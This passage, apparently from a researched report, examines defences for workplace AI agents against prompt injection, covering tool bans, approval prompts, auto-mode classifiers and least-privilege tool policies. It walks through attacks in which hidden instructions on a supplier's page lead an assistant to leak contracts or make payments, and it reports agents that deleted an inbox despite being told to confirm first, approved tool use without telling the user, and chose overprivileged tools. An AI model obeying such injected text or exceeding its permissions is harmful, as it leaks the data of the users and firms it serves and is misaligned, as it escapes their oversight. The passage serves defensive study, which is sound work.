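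That could happen if staff moved from a restricted assistant to an agent with full access to a work laptop. If they moved to a chatbot on a personal phone that can't reach the contracts folder, the risk of prompt injection would fall further. According to TechIntelPro's *Shadow AI Risks Rise* (2026), 63% of employees in BlackFog's survey thought it acceptable to use AI without IT oversight if the company had no approved option. Some of them would presumably accept an approved assistant with narrow permissions if the company offered one.

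Partial compliance with a ban protects private mailboxes better than it protects a shared folder. In the earlier example, each of the firm's 200 assistants has an independent 5% chance per year of falling for an injection. If a ban leaves 88 of them in use, the expected number of hijacked assistants falls from ten to 4.4, but the chance that at least one leaks the folder falls only from almost 100% to 98.9%. If the risk per assistant were 0.1%, the chance of a leak would fall from 18.1% to 8.4%. The reply to the evasion argument is therefore much stronger when each assistant is already fairly hard to hijack.

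A company can also look for unapproved agents without blocking them. Canale and Soulis built a free detector for Windows that checks which AI services a program contacts and asks the user to acknowledge a notice. In a small test on one computer, it found all 12 agents they had made for the test in most runs. An agent that ran intermittently appeared in about one scan in three. Repeated scans could give a company a rough minimum for the number of staff evading its rules.

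### Restrictions on OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that can read information on a computer and control its mouse and keyboard. In February 2026 the South Korean technology companies Naver, Kakao and Danggeun told staff not to use it at work. Kakao said its restriction, which covered the internal network and work devices, was meant to protect the company's information assets (Financial News, 2026).

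In March, Chinese government agencies and state-owned enterprises, including the largest banks, were warned not to install OpenClaw on office devices, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026). Several organisations also had to report existing installations so that they could be checked and possibly removed. For some staff, the ban extended to personal phones on the company's network, according to The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026).

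The reports explain why these organisations acted, but they don't say how many employees complied, how much work they lost or whether incidents became rarer. Digital Watch's *OpenClaw faces rising security pushback in South Korea* says OpenClaw's use kept growing despite the warnings, but that describes users generally, so it doesn't show that the bans failed inside the companies.

Kakao has also made PlayMCP, its public platform for MCP servers, work with OpenClaw, according to Digital Today. The apparent inconsistency partly reflects a difference in whose data could be exposed. An agent on a Kakao employee's laptop could expose the company's internal data, whereas a customer who connects OpenClaw to Kakao's calendar mostly puts their own data at risk.

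### When a restriction pays for itself

Herley's test also works for a whole company. In an invented example, a rule takes ten minutes a week from each of 1,000 employees for 46 working weeks a year, and an hour of their time is worth $60. The company loses about 7,667 hours, or $460,000, a year. If the rule lowers the yearly chance of a serious incident by five percentage points, it pays for itself only if an incident would cost more than $460,000 ÷ 0.05, or $9.2 million. The table shows how this break-even cost changes with two of the inputs.

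| Time lost per employee per week | Chance falls by 1 point | Chance falls by 5 points | Chance falls by 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | $9.2 million | $1.84 million | $0.46 million |
| 10 minutes | $46 million | $9.2 million | $2.3 million |
| 30 minutes | $138 million | $27.6 million | $6.9 million |

The same proportional change in any input has an equally large effect, so doubling the minutes lost changes the break-even cost as much as halving the fall in risk. But a company knows its headcount and wages and can measure the minutes lost in a trial, while it has very little idea how much a rule lowers the chance of an incident. That makes the fall in risk the most important input in practice. Overestimating it also causes a larger error than underestimating it. If the company assumes a fall of five percentage points and the true figure is one, the break-even cost is $36.8 million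 higher than it calculated. If the true figure is nine, the break-even cost is about $4.1 million lower.

A rule is less likely to prevent an incident if staff ignore it, and evasion may also make incidents more expensive. Canale and Soulis cite an IBM study in which breaches cost organisations with a lot of unapproved AI use $670,000 more on average, although these organisations may have had weaker security in other ways.

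The calculation is most useful for comparing two rules. Suppose a ban on all extensions has the costs and benefits above, while an allow-list takes only two minutes a week and still lowers the chance of an incident by four points. The allow-list saves money if an incident would cost more than $2.3 million. Replacing it with the ban would cost another $368,000 a year and lower the chance by one more point, which is worth the money only if an incident would cost more than $36.8 million. If an incident would cost $10 million, a company would come out $40,000 a year ahead with the ban, but $308,000 ahead with the allow-list.

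These are averages over many years, and a company that couldn't survive a $10 million loss might sensibly pay more to avoid one. The same test applies to other defences that take up time or reduce the work done, such as approval prompts that interrupt staff and agent designs that leave some tasks unfinished.

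## Asking the user to approve each action

An employer that doesn't want to ban an assistant can require it to show an approval prompt, which asks the user to confirm an action before the assistant carries it out. But the user then has to spot an attack, usually within seconds and in the middle of other work.

### When software asks for permission

| When the software asks | What the user has to judge | What the user knows at that moment |
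|---|---|---|
| At installation | Whether to trust a program with everything it may do later | A list of capabilities, but no task |
| For one site or session | Whether to trust the agent there until the permission ends | The current task, but not the later steps |
| Before a single action | Whether this action should go ahead | The action, but often little about the steps that led to it |

A buyer gives an assistant permission to use her mailbox when she connects it at installation, perhaps months before the assistant opens a supplier's page. When she lets it work on the supplier's site, she doesn't know about the instruction hidden there. Only a prompt for a single action can show her the specific email the assistant is about to send and the address it will go to.

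Permission for a session can also last longer than the user expects. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, reopening an old session restored its access to the user's folders, and they found no setting in the app to revoke it.

Asking the user to approve each action works as a defence only if the approval request appears before the harm occurs and describes the action truthfully. The user must also read the request, recognise a bad action, and be the only one who can answer.

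### Whether the prompt is timely and truthful

In the supplier case, asking the user before the assistant sends mail would give them a chance to refuse before any data leaves. But data can also leave without the assistant sending mail, as it did through an image's address in EchoLeak. ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser, had no permission settings for that browser when Michael and Roesner tested it, and it opened Gmail without asking.

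The rule that triggers the approval prompt also has to be in software outside the model. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to.

An accurate prompt can still give the user very little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without prompts. In 31, the prompt didn't give them enough information, often because it showed a command and not its effect. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. The "Share" button that LayerX renamed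 "Request feedback" poses the same problem, since a prompt to click "Request feedback" would have matched the label on the page.

### How many people read the prompt

The classic measurements of whether users read and understand permission requests come from phones. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) surveyed 308 Android users and observed 25 in a laboratory. At the time, Android listed an app's permissions before installation. In the laboratory, 17% looked at the list and 42% didn't know that permissions existed, according to slides by a co-author, Egelman (2012). Only 3% of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant.

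People who work with agents get far more prompts than that. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that Claude Code users accepted 93% of them, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%. These rates don't prove that people aren't reading the prompts, because if 99% of prompts were harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them.

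An experiment in the August article is better evidence. In it, 1,053 paid testers did coding work in a test environment without knowing which behaviour was under study. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session but about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. This is consistent with habituation, the tendency of people to pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it.

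The exact figure may be unreliable, because the testers had less to lose than developers working on their own code and Anthropic published the result to justify replacing approval prompts. But the test commands were meant to be obviously dangerous, and the danger in an injected email is usually harder to spot.

Users describe themselves as more careful than this. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. The true share may be higher, because users often don't notice when their oversight lapses, according to *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a small study of everyday AI use.

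Many people avoid approval prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

### When the recipient is right and the attachment is wrong

If the buyer does read every prompt, she would probably refuse to send the contracts folder to an address she has never seen. But the hidden instruction could ask for a comparison of all current offers, so that the supplier can match the best one. The assistant copies a rival's quote into a file called comparison.pdf and asks to send it to the supplier. She did ask for a reply to this supplier, and the prompt doesn't show where the file's contents came from.

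Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested cases like this one. In their main example, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but an injected note leads the agent to build the attachment from raw invoice rows. Eighty volunteers each used one of four kinds of prompt to judge 12 proposed actions, half of which broke the user's instructions.

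| What the prompt showed | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

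The consequence prompt stated in plain words that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. It did best, but with 20 people per prompt, its advantage over the log could be chance. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Where a violation depended on several linked steps, people approved 7 of 30 with the log and 7 of 30 with the consequence prompt. Real attacks are also much rarer than one in two, so people at work would probably be less alert than these volunteers.

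The fuller prompt takes about twice as long to answer as the short one. At 33 seconds each, 18 prompts a week take ten minutes, which cost the 1,000-person company in the earlier example $460,000 a year.

People also approve unrequested actions that look helpful. In Yan's study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Those asked to approve each action individually still allowed 40.3% of the seven. Some of these approvals were probably intentional, since 88% allowed a call to the airport to confirm a flight. Excluding that call, they allowed 32.4%. About a third let the agent read private messages.

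Technical expertise may not help users much in spotting an attack. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people work with compromised agents, including one that handled email. Only 8.6% noticed the deception, and technical experts did worse than others in some scenarios. The study did not test whether people would refuse an approval prompt. Li and colleagues recommend warnings that interrupt the work and take little effort to check.

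### Whether only the user can answer

In July 2026, two months after Anthropic's partial fix for ClaudeBleed, researchers reported that another installed extension could imitate a user's approval in Claude's extension. An approval button should therefore be in a part of the browser or operating system that web pages and other extensions can't control. Each approval should also apply to one exact action, so that nobody can reuse it for another.

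Michael and Roesner set a tool in the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval" and found that one of the vendor's models sometimes approved the action without notifying the user, for example when Claude created an email draft. A draft does little harm, but users could prevent these automatic approvals only by removing Claude's access to the tool. Claude Code is stricter about settings that come with somebody else's files. If a project's settings file would turn off all permission checks, Claude Code starts with manual approval instead, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

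### Asking only about risky actions

If people stop reading after many prompts, software can ask less often. It could let the agent read and draft freely, and require approval only for actions that are hard to undo or that send something outside. The buyer would then get one prompt, for the reply to the supplier. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% of practitioners said they already check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully than other requests.

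The software then has to know which actions are risky. Yan built a classifier that sorts tools by consequence, using their names, descriptions and inputs. In simulations that blocked one category of action at a time, it missed 14% of the tools in that category. Yan didn't test deliberately misleading descriptions, such as those used in tool poisoning, and considers the classifier too unreliable to be a security boundary on its own.

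Fewer prompts did not make Yan's participants more careful either. One group set rules in advance for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private data, choosing "ask" rather than "allow" or "never" for 81% of them. They then got 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18, but approved 66.8% of the out-of-task actions they were asked about. For another group, a model handled eight of the required actions and left the other ten actions to the user, including all seven out-of-task ones. This group approved 46.1% of the out-of-task actions.

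The comparison with the rule-setting group is weaker than it looks, because Yan added some of its members later without random assignment. Eighteen prompts in a day are also too few to show much about fatigue, since Anthropic's testers were at their worst after 50. But the study still suggests that showing people the right prompts isn't enough if the action looks useful.

### Approving a whole plan

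Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of single permission requests, according to Anthropic. The difference suggests that people read plans more closely, though some users presumably reject plans because they want a different approach to the code, not because of safety concerns.

Approving a plan also helps against injection, because the user can do it before the agent reads any untrusted content. The buyer could approve "read the quote, open the supplier's page, compare them, reply to the supplier", and the hidden instruction could not have influenced that list. This protects her only if software outside the agent enforces the plan. In GrantBox, where nothing enforced it, most attacks still succeeded against agents that planned first.

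An enforced plan would stop the email to a stranger. It would probably not stop comparison.pdf, because the plan she approved includes a reply to the supplier that the assistant had not yet written.

### Letting a classifier decide

Michael and Roesner found that commercial agents mostly make users choose between frequent prompts and a model that reviews actions with little transparency or user control. Claude Code's form of model review is called auto mode. Read-only tools and edits inside the project folder run without review. Other actions, such as shell commands and calls to outside services, go to a classifier. The classifier first runs a quick check that leans towards blocking, then runs a slower check with written reasoning on whatever the first one flagged.

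The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the pages and files the agent has read, so an injected instruction can't reach it directly. In the supplier case, the classifier would receive the buyer's request to compare and reply, followed by a call that mails the contracts folder to a stranger. It should block that call because the buyer never asked for it.

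In its March tests, Anthropic found that auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out, and 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. With only 52 cases, the true value of that last rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites outside testing that found a miss rate of up to 81%, with 36.8% of actions outside the classifier's scope.

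In the experiment with 1,053 testers, the classifier blocked 89.0% of the dangerous commands, far more than the testers did. The testers refused only six of the 116 commands the classifier missed, so adding their review would have raised the total to 89.6%.

The evidence on prompt injection is harder to interpret. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks off, so most of the protection came from the models. OpenAI's equivalent reviewer made a clearer difference, cutting the attack success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. The attacks were designed for an older Claude model and did not adapt to either reviewer. Nasr and colleagues showed how badly filters can perform once attackers adapt.

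Claude Code now starts in auto mode on every plan, according to its handbook. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, it goes back to asking the user for approval. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

A classifier of this design could still miss the wrong attachment. It doesn't receive the files the agent has read, so it may be unable to detect that comparison.pdf contains a rival's quote. It would also do badly against prompt forcing, because it would treat a malicious extension's request as the buyer's own. An approval prompt that other extensions can't answer is more useful against that attack, because the buyer would see a request to approve an email she had never asked for.

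## Giving the agent only the tool permissions its task needs

An approval prompt interrupts the buyer each time her assistant tries to act. If somebody lists in advance the actions her task needs, software can allow those and refuse the rest without asking her. This works well against actions the task never needs, such as emailing a stranger, but less well when the attacker can misuse an action the task does need.

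### How software checks a tool call

The details of a tool call are known as its arguments. For an email, they are the recipients, the subject, the text and any attachments. A checker between the agent and its tools handles each call as follows:

1. The agent proposes a call.
2. The checker compares the tool and its arguments with a policy, which is a list of rules.
3. The checker lets the call run, refuses it, or asks the user to decide.

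The checker is ordinary software that doesn't read the supplier's page or the agent's reasons, so an instruction on the page can't change how it checks a call. It only covers calls that pass through it, so a tool the agent can reach another way is unprotected.

Many agents don't check whether a particular tool call, with its actual arguments, should go ahead. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, a 2026 audit, examined three packages for building agents: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let the developer choose which tools the agent has, but none of them checks individual calls by default.

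The login to the outside service doesn't fill this gap. Most connectors use OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. Access is divided into scopes, such as permission to read mail or to send it. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) points out that a scope covers a type of action but not its details. The scope for sending mail therefore covers an email to a stranger as well as a reply to the supplier.

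### Why the check has to be outside the model

A developer could instead write the rules into the model's instructions. Uppala (2026), in *Prompts Don't Protect*, tested how well models follow such rules. The test used 507 tools modelled on real services, each belonging to a domain such as payments or analytics, and 200 requests that tried to get an agent from one domain to use a tool from another. Some requests named the forbidden action, some only implied it, and some claimed special authority, such as a supposed finance chief asking an analytics agent for an urgent refund. The rest put a forbidden request after a harmless one.

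The table shows how often each model chose a forbidden tool.

| Model | No rules | List of permitted tools in the instructions | Forbidden tools removed by software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

In the last column, a program between the agent and its MCP servers hid the forbidden tools from the model. It also checked each call, in case the model named a tool it had not been shown. The zeros in that column result from this design and would be the same for any model. The program typically took about 1.5 milliseconds to prepare the list of tools.

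The middle column probably makes written rules look worse than they are, because Uppala forced the models to call a tool every time. A separate test let the models decline to call one, and included 100 requests that the permitted tools could not fulfil. With the list in the instructions, Haiku made no call for 99% of these requests, but Llama did so for only 13%. Newer and larger models may also follow written rules better, but a developer who relies on such rules has to test each new model again, whereas the software check works with any model. The check only controls which tools the agent can use, so an assistant with permission to send mail could still send it to anyone.

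Models also choose more powerful tools than they need when nobody is attacking them. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, gave 11 models 544 simulated tasks, each with six tools. All six could complete the task, but three had more power than it required. For a question about a calendar, one tool might read only the calendar while another could also open the user's email and files. The researchers made the weaker tools fail temporarily, for instance with a connection error, and gave the agent up to five turns.

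Six of the models used an unnecessarily powerful tool in more than 30% of the tasks. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, but below 10% for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. Models chose stronger tools much more often after weaker ones failed. GPT-5.2 chose a stronger tool immediately in only 5 tasks, but did so in another 13 after trying one weaker tool and in 35 after trying two.

Some of these choices seem forgivable, since trying a different kind of tool after two have failed is a sensible way to finish a job. The researchers counted it as a mistake because a third weak tool was still available. However, an injected instruction can do more harm once the agent has switched to an administrator's tool. Yang and colleagues found that instructions to prefer weaker tools helped only a little once tools began to fail, while extra training helped much more. A policy that leaves out the stronger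 tools prevents the switch in any model.

### Progent's rules and how they change

The most fully developed system of this kind is Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025; last revised May 2026). Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids it, and can set conditions on its arguments. A condition can compare numbers, look for a value in a list or match a text pattern. Progent applies the rules that forbid a call first, and it blocks any call that no rule allows. The agent then normally gets an error message with the reason and a reminder of the user's task, so it can carry on. A rule can instead stop the agent or ask the user.

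A language model writes the rules for each task. It reads the user's request and the list of tools before the agent starts, so it hasn't yet seen any text from an attacker. An organisation can add permanent rules that take priority over the model's.

The first set of rules is sometimes too narrow. In one example, a user asks the agent to do whatever a particular email says. Only after opening the email does the agent learn that it has to summarise recent messages and post the summary on Slack. Progent therefore lets the model revise the policy during the task:

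1. The model decides whether the latest call could make a revision necessary. It sees the request and the call, but not the result.
2. If a revision could be necessary, the model reads the result and drafts a new policy.
3. A solver, which is a program that settles logical questions exactly, determines whether the new policy would allow any call that the old one blocked.

If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when A(P′) ⊆ A(P), meaning that it allows nothing new. Any other revision needs approval. In the example, permission to post on Slack is new, so it needs approval. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, limiting posts to that name narrows the policy and needs no approval. If an injected email persuades the model to add permission to write to an outsider, the solver detects the expansion. An attacker who fools the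 model can therefore make the policy too strict for the task, but can't loosen it without someone's approval.

Progent cut the attack success rate against an agent running GPT-4o from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Only 6% of the revisions on AgentDojo needed approval. Shi and colleagues report that the agents remained about as useful as before. For an earlier version, utility on AgentDojo was 76.3% with Progent and 79.4% without.

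The solver's findings did not affect the 1.0% rate, because the system in the main tests approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The protection came from the policy model, which seldom granted what the attackers wanted. The first policy, without revisions, reduced the rate to 2.5%. Refusing all expansions did slightly better than approving them all, and a careful human reviewer brought the rate to zero. That reviewer knew never to allow payments to unrestricted recipients, but the evidence on approval prompts suggests that many users would be less careful.

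Shi and colleagues also tried three attacks designed to defeat Progent, including text instructing the policy model to allow every tool. The attack success rate rose only marginally. This is encouraging, but the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had also looked strong in their developers' tests, and nobody has reported a comparable effort to break Progent.

### Calculating the smallest set of permissions

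*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) calculates permissions instead of having a model write them. It uses the services' own documentation, which lists the functions that each OAuth scope allows. If one scope allows everything that another does and more, MiniScope treats it as broader. The agent submits the calls it plans to make, and a solver finds the smallest set of scopes that covers them.

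The solver counts the functions that each scope opens, then selects scopes so that at least one covers each planned call and the sum of their counts is as small as possible. Choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately can give a larger sum, because one scope can cover several calls. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 functions are available through more than one branch of the hierarchy.

*Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that MiniScope's developers don't discuss whether the smallest set of scopes is unique. Two sets can both be minimal without either containing the other, and the choice then depends on the cost formula. Counting functions is crude because it assigns the same cost to a function that deletes mail as to one that lists folders. Developers can substitute their own costs.

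If the plan needs a new scope, MiniScope prompts the user for permission. The user can refuse, or allow the scope once, for the session or permanently. MiniScope holds the user's credentials, so the agent can't bypass this check. For example, a user might ask the agent to reply to a message that contains an instruction to delete the email afterwards. The agent's new plan includes the deletion, which needs much wider access to Gmail, and the user can refuse this unexpected request.

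Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on ten real services, such as Gmail and Slack, with requests that a language model had written. MiniScope made the agent at most 7% slower. When language models chose the permissions instead, commercial models found the best set 70% to 83% of the time and open models 20% to 34%. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, the confirmation rate ranged from 18% to 60%, depending on the type of user. The evaluation did not measure how often attacks succeeded.

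MiniScope can't limit a permission more finely than the service's scopes do. If the buyer has allowed her assistant to send mail, MiniScope will let it email a stranger as well as the supplier. MiniScope could still stop the theft of the contracts at an earlier step, when the assistant needs her permission to open the shared folder, unless she has already granted that permission for other work.

### A policy for the buyer's assistant

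A checker that looks at arguments can be stricter. A short policy for the buyer's task might be:

1. Allow the assistant to read her mail and files.
2. Allow it to open pages on the supplier's website.
3. Allow it to send one email, to the supplier's address in her contacts and nobody else.
4. Refuse every other call.

The address has to come from her contacts because an attacker could put a different one on the page. Enforcing the one-email limit requires a checker that counts emails, which Progent's conditions don't do because they apply only to the arguments of a single call. The first rule is broad, but Shi and colleagues also allowed non-sensitive reading tools throughout their AgentDojo tests so that the agent could gather the information it needed.

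In the original attack, the assistant can open the contracts folder under the first rule, but the checker refuses the email because its recipient doesn't match the third rule. The assistant can still reply to the supplier. The second rule also stops the assistant from putting the contracts' text into the address of a page on another site, much as the EchoLeak attack used the address of an image. These rules apply even if nobody recognises the instruction as an attack.

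### When the supplier is the attacker

Now suppose the supplier planted the instruction, which is for buyers to attach their current contracts to their replies. As with comparison.pdf, the email goes to the right recipient with the wrong attachment. The checker allows it because the address is in the buyer's contacts and the assistant has sent no other emails, so the contracts go out with the reply.

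Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, measured a similar weakness in AgentDojo's simulated bank. Their rules allowed payments only to accounts that the user had named or paid before. No money reached the attacker's account in 288 attack runs, but in 8 of them the agent sent an injected payment to somebody the user had paid before, so an attacker who was already a payee would have received the money.

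For the task as the buyer first described it, a good policy would limit the assistant to this supplier's own emails and website, because the reply could then reveal very little that the supplier doesn't already know. Having the checker forbid attachments isn't enough, because the assistant can paste the contracts into the email. Blocking the folder isn't enough either, because any rival's quote would still be in the inbox.

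Limiting the assistant's permissions stops being enough if the task changes slightly. The buyer might ask whether the quote agrees with her existing contract, or whether a rival is cheaper. The assistant then has to read confidential documents and write to the supplier in the same task. A checker could search the email for a contract number or a price, but the assistant can express the same information in other words. The checker would need a record of where the information came from, which labels on the data could provide.

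Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that need only the permissions the task requires, so they left out two AgentDojo attacks that got the agent to choose a particular hotel. Zhu and colleagues exclude attacks that change a call's arguments but stay within the scopes the user has granted.

### Who should write the policy

An administrator can write rules before anyone uses the agent, and neither the user nor an attacker can easily change them. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Akidau and colleagues, 2026) describes Millstone, a system in which whoever is responsible for the data sets the maximum access. The agent's developer can reduce that access but never extend it. Millstone can also remove records or fields from a tool's result before the model reads them.

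The researchers work for Redpanda Data, which uses a fuller version of the system. They ran 3,621 trials with simulated versions of Jira and ServiceNow, which companies use to track work and requests. A trial failed if protected data reached the agent, an exact protected value appeared in its answer, or a forbidden action went through. In the main comparison, the failure rate fell from 57.6% to 0.2% with the system. The share of requests the agents fulfilled also fell, from 79.1% to 60.9%. Some of that drop was intended, because agents without the system sometimes fulfilled a request using data they shouldn't have seen. The share of trials in which the agent did useful work without a disclosure rose by about 22 percentage points.

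Mandatory access control is a set of rules that users and programs can't override. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to agents through a system called SEAgent, which gives every agent, tool and database fixed security labels and records how information moves between them. Administrators write rules about those movements. In the paper's smart-home setting, one agent can both read guests' messages and open the front door. A rule could block the agent from using the door tool after it has read a guest's message, whatever the message says.

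SEAgent also covers cases where one agent asks a more powerful agent to act for it, which is another form of the confused deputy problem. Ji and colleagues report a 0% success rate for every type of attack they tested. They assume that the tools come from a trusted supplier, so the result does not cover malicious MCP servers. It also depends on correct labels and on rules that cover the right data flows.

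An administrator doesn't know which supplier the buyer will email today, so a company-wide rule might allow email to every business contact, including hundreds of companies that shouldn't see each other's contracts. The buyer knows which supplier she will email, but she is unlikely to write a rule for every task. When Yan asked people to set general rules for an agent, they mostly chose to have it ask them each time, which brings back approval prompts.

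A model can write a rule for each task by reading the user's request. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, combine such rules with limits set by an administrator. Their system turns the user's message into a short-lived certificate that lists what the agent may do. Attachments, web pages and tool results can't add to the certificate, and the certificate can't exceed the administrator's rules. No unsafe action ran in their end-to-end tests, but the system accepted unsafe proposals as drafts at rates between 9% and 27%. A stricter version eliminated these drafts but completed far fewer legitimate tasks. Zhu and Wang conclude that the main remaining difficulty is making the certificate precise.

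The buyer's firm would probably do best to combine permanent limits set by an administrator with narrower rules set by a model for each task. It would still need to check that the model's rules are narrow enough. A log of ordinary work won't show this, because an unnecessary permission may go unused until an attacker exploits it. *Ajar* (2026) measures how narrow a defence's rules are by presenting the defence with calls that the agent did not make and counting how many it would have allowed.

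### When a model writes policy after reading untrusted text

The safest time for a model to write a policy is before the agent reads anything from outside, but a policy written that early often leaves out something the task needs. In tests reported in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026), at least 15% of legitimate tasks needed a tool that was missing from the plan. Allowing only the planned tools blocked 16.2% of legitimate tasks and still let about 10% of attacks succeed. To complete the blocked tasks, the system has to change its policy while the agent is working, using new information that may come from an attacker.

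*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that a malicious tool result could lead the model to relax Progent's rules. The solver in Progent's latest version prevents this from happening unnoticed, but it can't distinguish a necessary expansion of permissions from a malicious one, because both allow more calls. Someone still has to judge the request, or the system has to refuse all expansions and leave some tasks unfinished.

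DRIFT, a system developed by Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), handles changes according to their level of risk. Before the agent reads any outside text, a model writes a sequence of expected tool calls and a checklist for their arguments. If a user asks for a flight from Paris to London, the checklist catches an injected request for a flight from London to New York, even though both use the same booking tool.

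If the agent departs from the sequence, DRIFT classifies the unexpected call:

- A call that only reads information goes ahead.
- A call that changes data or affects a third party goes to a model, which compares it with the user's request.
- If that model doesn't find that the call fits the request, DRIFT asks the user. The tests counted this as a refusal.

DRIFT uses another model to check tool results for instructions that conflict with the user's request, and removes those instructions before they enter the agent's memory. With GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo, the attack success rate fell from 30.7% to 1.4%.

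DRIFT's first policy is safe from injection, but its later decisions are less safe. A model judges whether an unexpected action fits the user's request, and a believable business reason could mislead it. Another component filters out instructions, but attackers who adapt have beaten many filters. DRIFT also allows all reading, so the buyer's assistant could open the contracts folder. That does no harm by itself, but the assistant could then send the contracts in an email that the original plan allows.

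NOMOS avoids these decisions by translating a company's written policy into rules on tool calls before the agent is in use. A language model extracts candidate rules from the document, and ordinary software then checks them for errors. Checking each of the agent's calls against the rules takes microseconds and involves no model.

The error check was essential. One policy told the agent to identify the customer before doing anything else. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the agent had identified the customer, including the two tools it needed for identification. Another rule would have required the customer's confirmation just to look up a flight. NOMOS had to repair or reject 37% of the candidate rules for an airline and 13% of those for a shop because of structural faults. The developers also replayed the rules against recordings of earlier work and found one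 that would have refused 95.9% of the calls to one tool in runs that had completed their task correctly.

Yu and colleagues compared NOMOS with Progent on AgentDojo's banking tasks, using the same openly available model for both.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Utility under attack | Utility without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 64.9% | 79.2% |
| Progent, with rules from each request | 5.6% | 52.1% | 62.5% |
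| NOMOS, with rules from a written policy | 0.0% | 67.4% | 70.8% |

The comparison comes from NOMOS's developers and covers only 16 tasks. The difference in utility without an attack could easily be due to chance. Progent did better in its own developers' tests, which used a different model and all four AgentDojo settings.

The 16 attacks that still got past Progent all involved requests such as "pay the bill, like last month" or a refund to somebody in the transaction history. These requests didn't include an account number, so a model that had read only the request couldn't limit the payment to the right account. NOMOS blocked payments to the attacker's account in these tasks because its rule compared the recipient with the accounts the user had named or paid before.

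That rule also blocked a legitimate payment, because the account number appeared only in the bill the agent had to read. The buyer would have the same problem with a new supplier whose address appears only on its website. If the policy allows only her existing contacts, the checker will block the reply she asked for. If the assistant can take the address from the page, whoever controls the page chooses where the reply goes. Asking her to confirm the address takes a few seconds the first time, and the checker can apply the rule automatically after that.

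## Keeping untrusted text away from the agent's decisions

A checker that compares the recipient with the buyer's contacts can stop an email to a stranger, but it has no record of where the email's text came from. Some researchers have therefore changed the agent so that text an outsider could have written can supply data, such as a price, but cannot determine which actions the agent takes. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, say that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger a harmful action. They think general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to meet this standard, so each of their designs rules out some kinds of task.

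### One model that acts and one that reads

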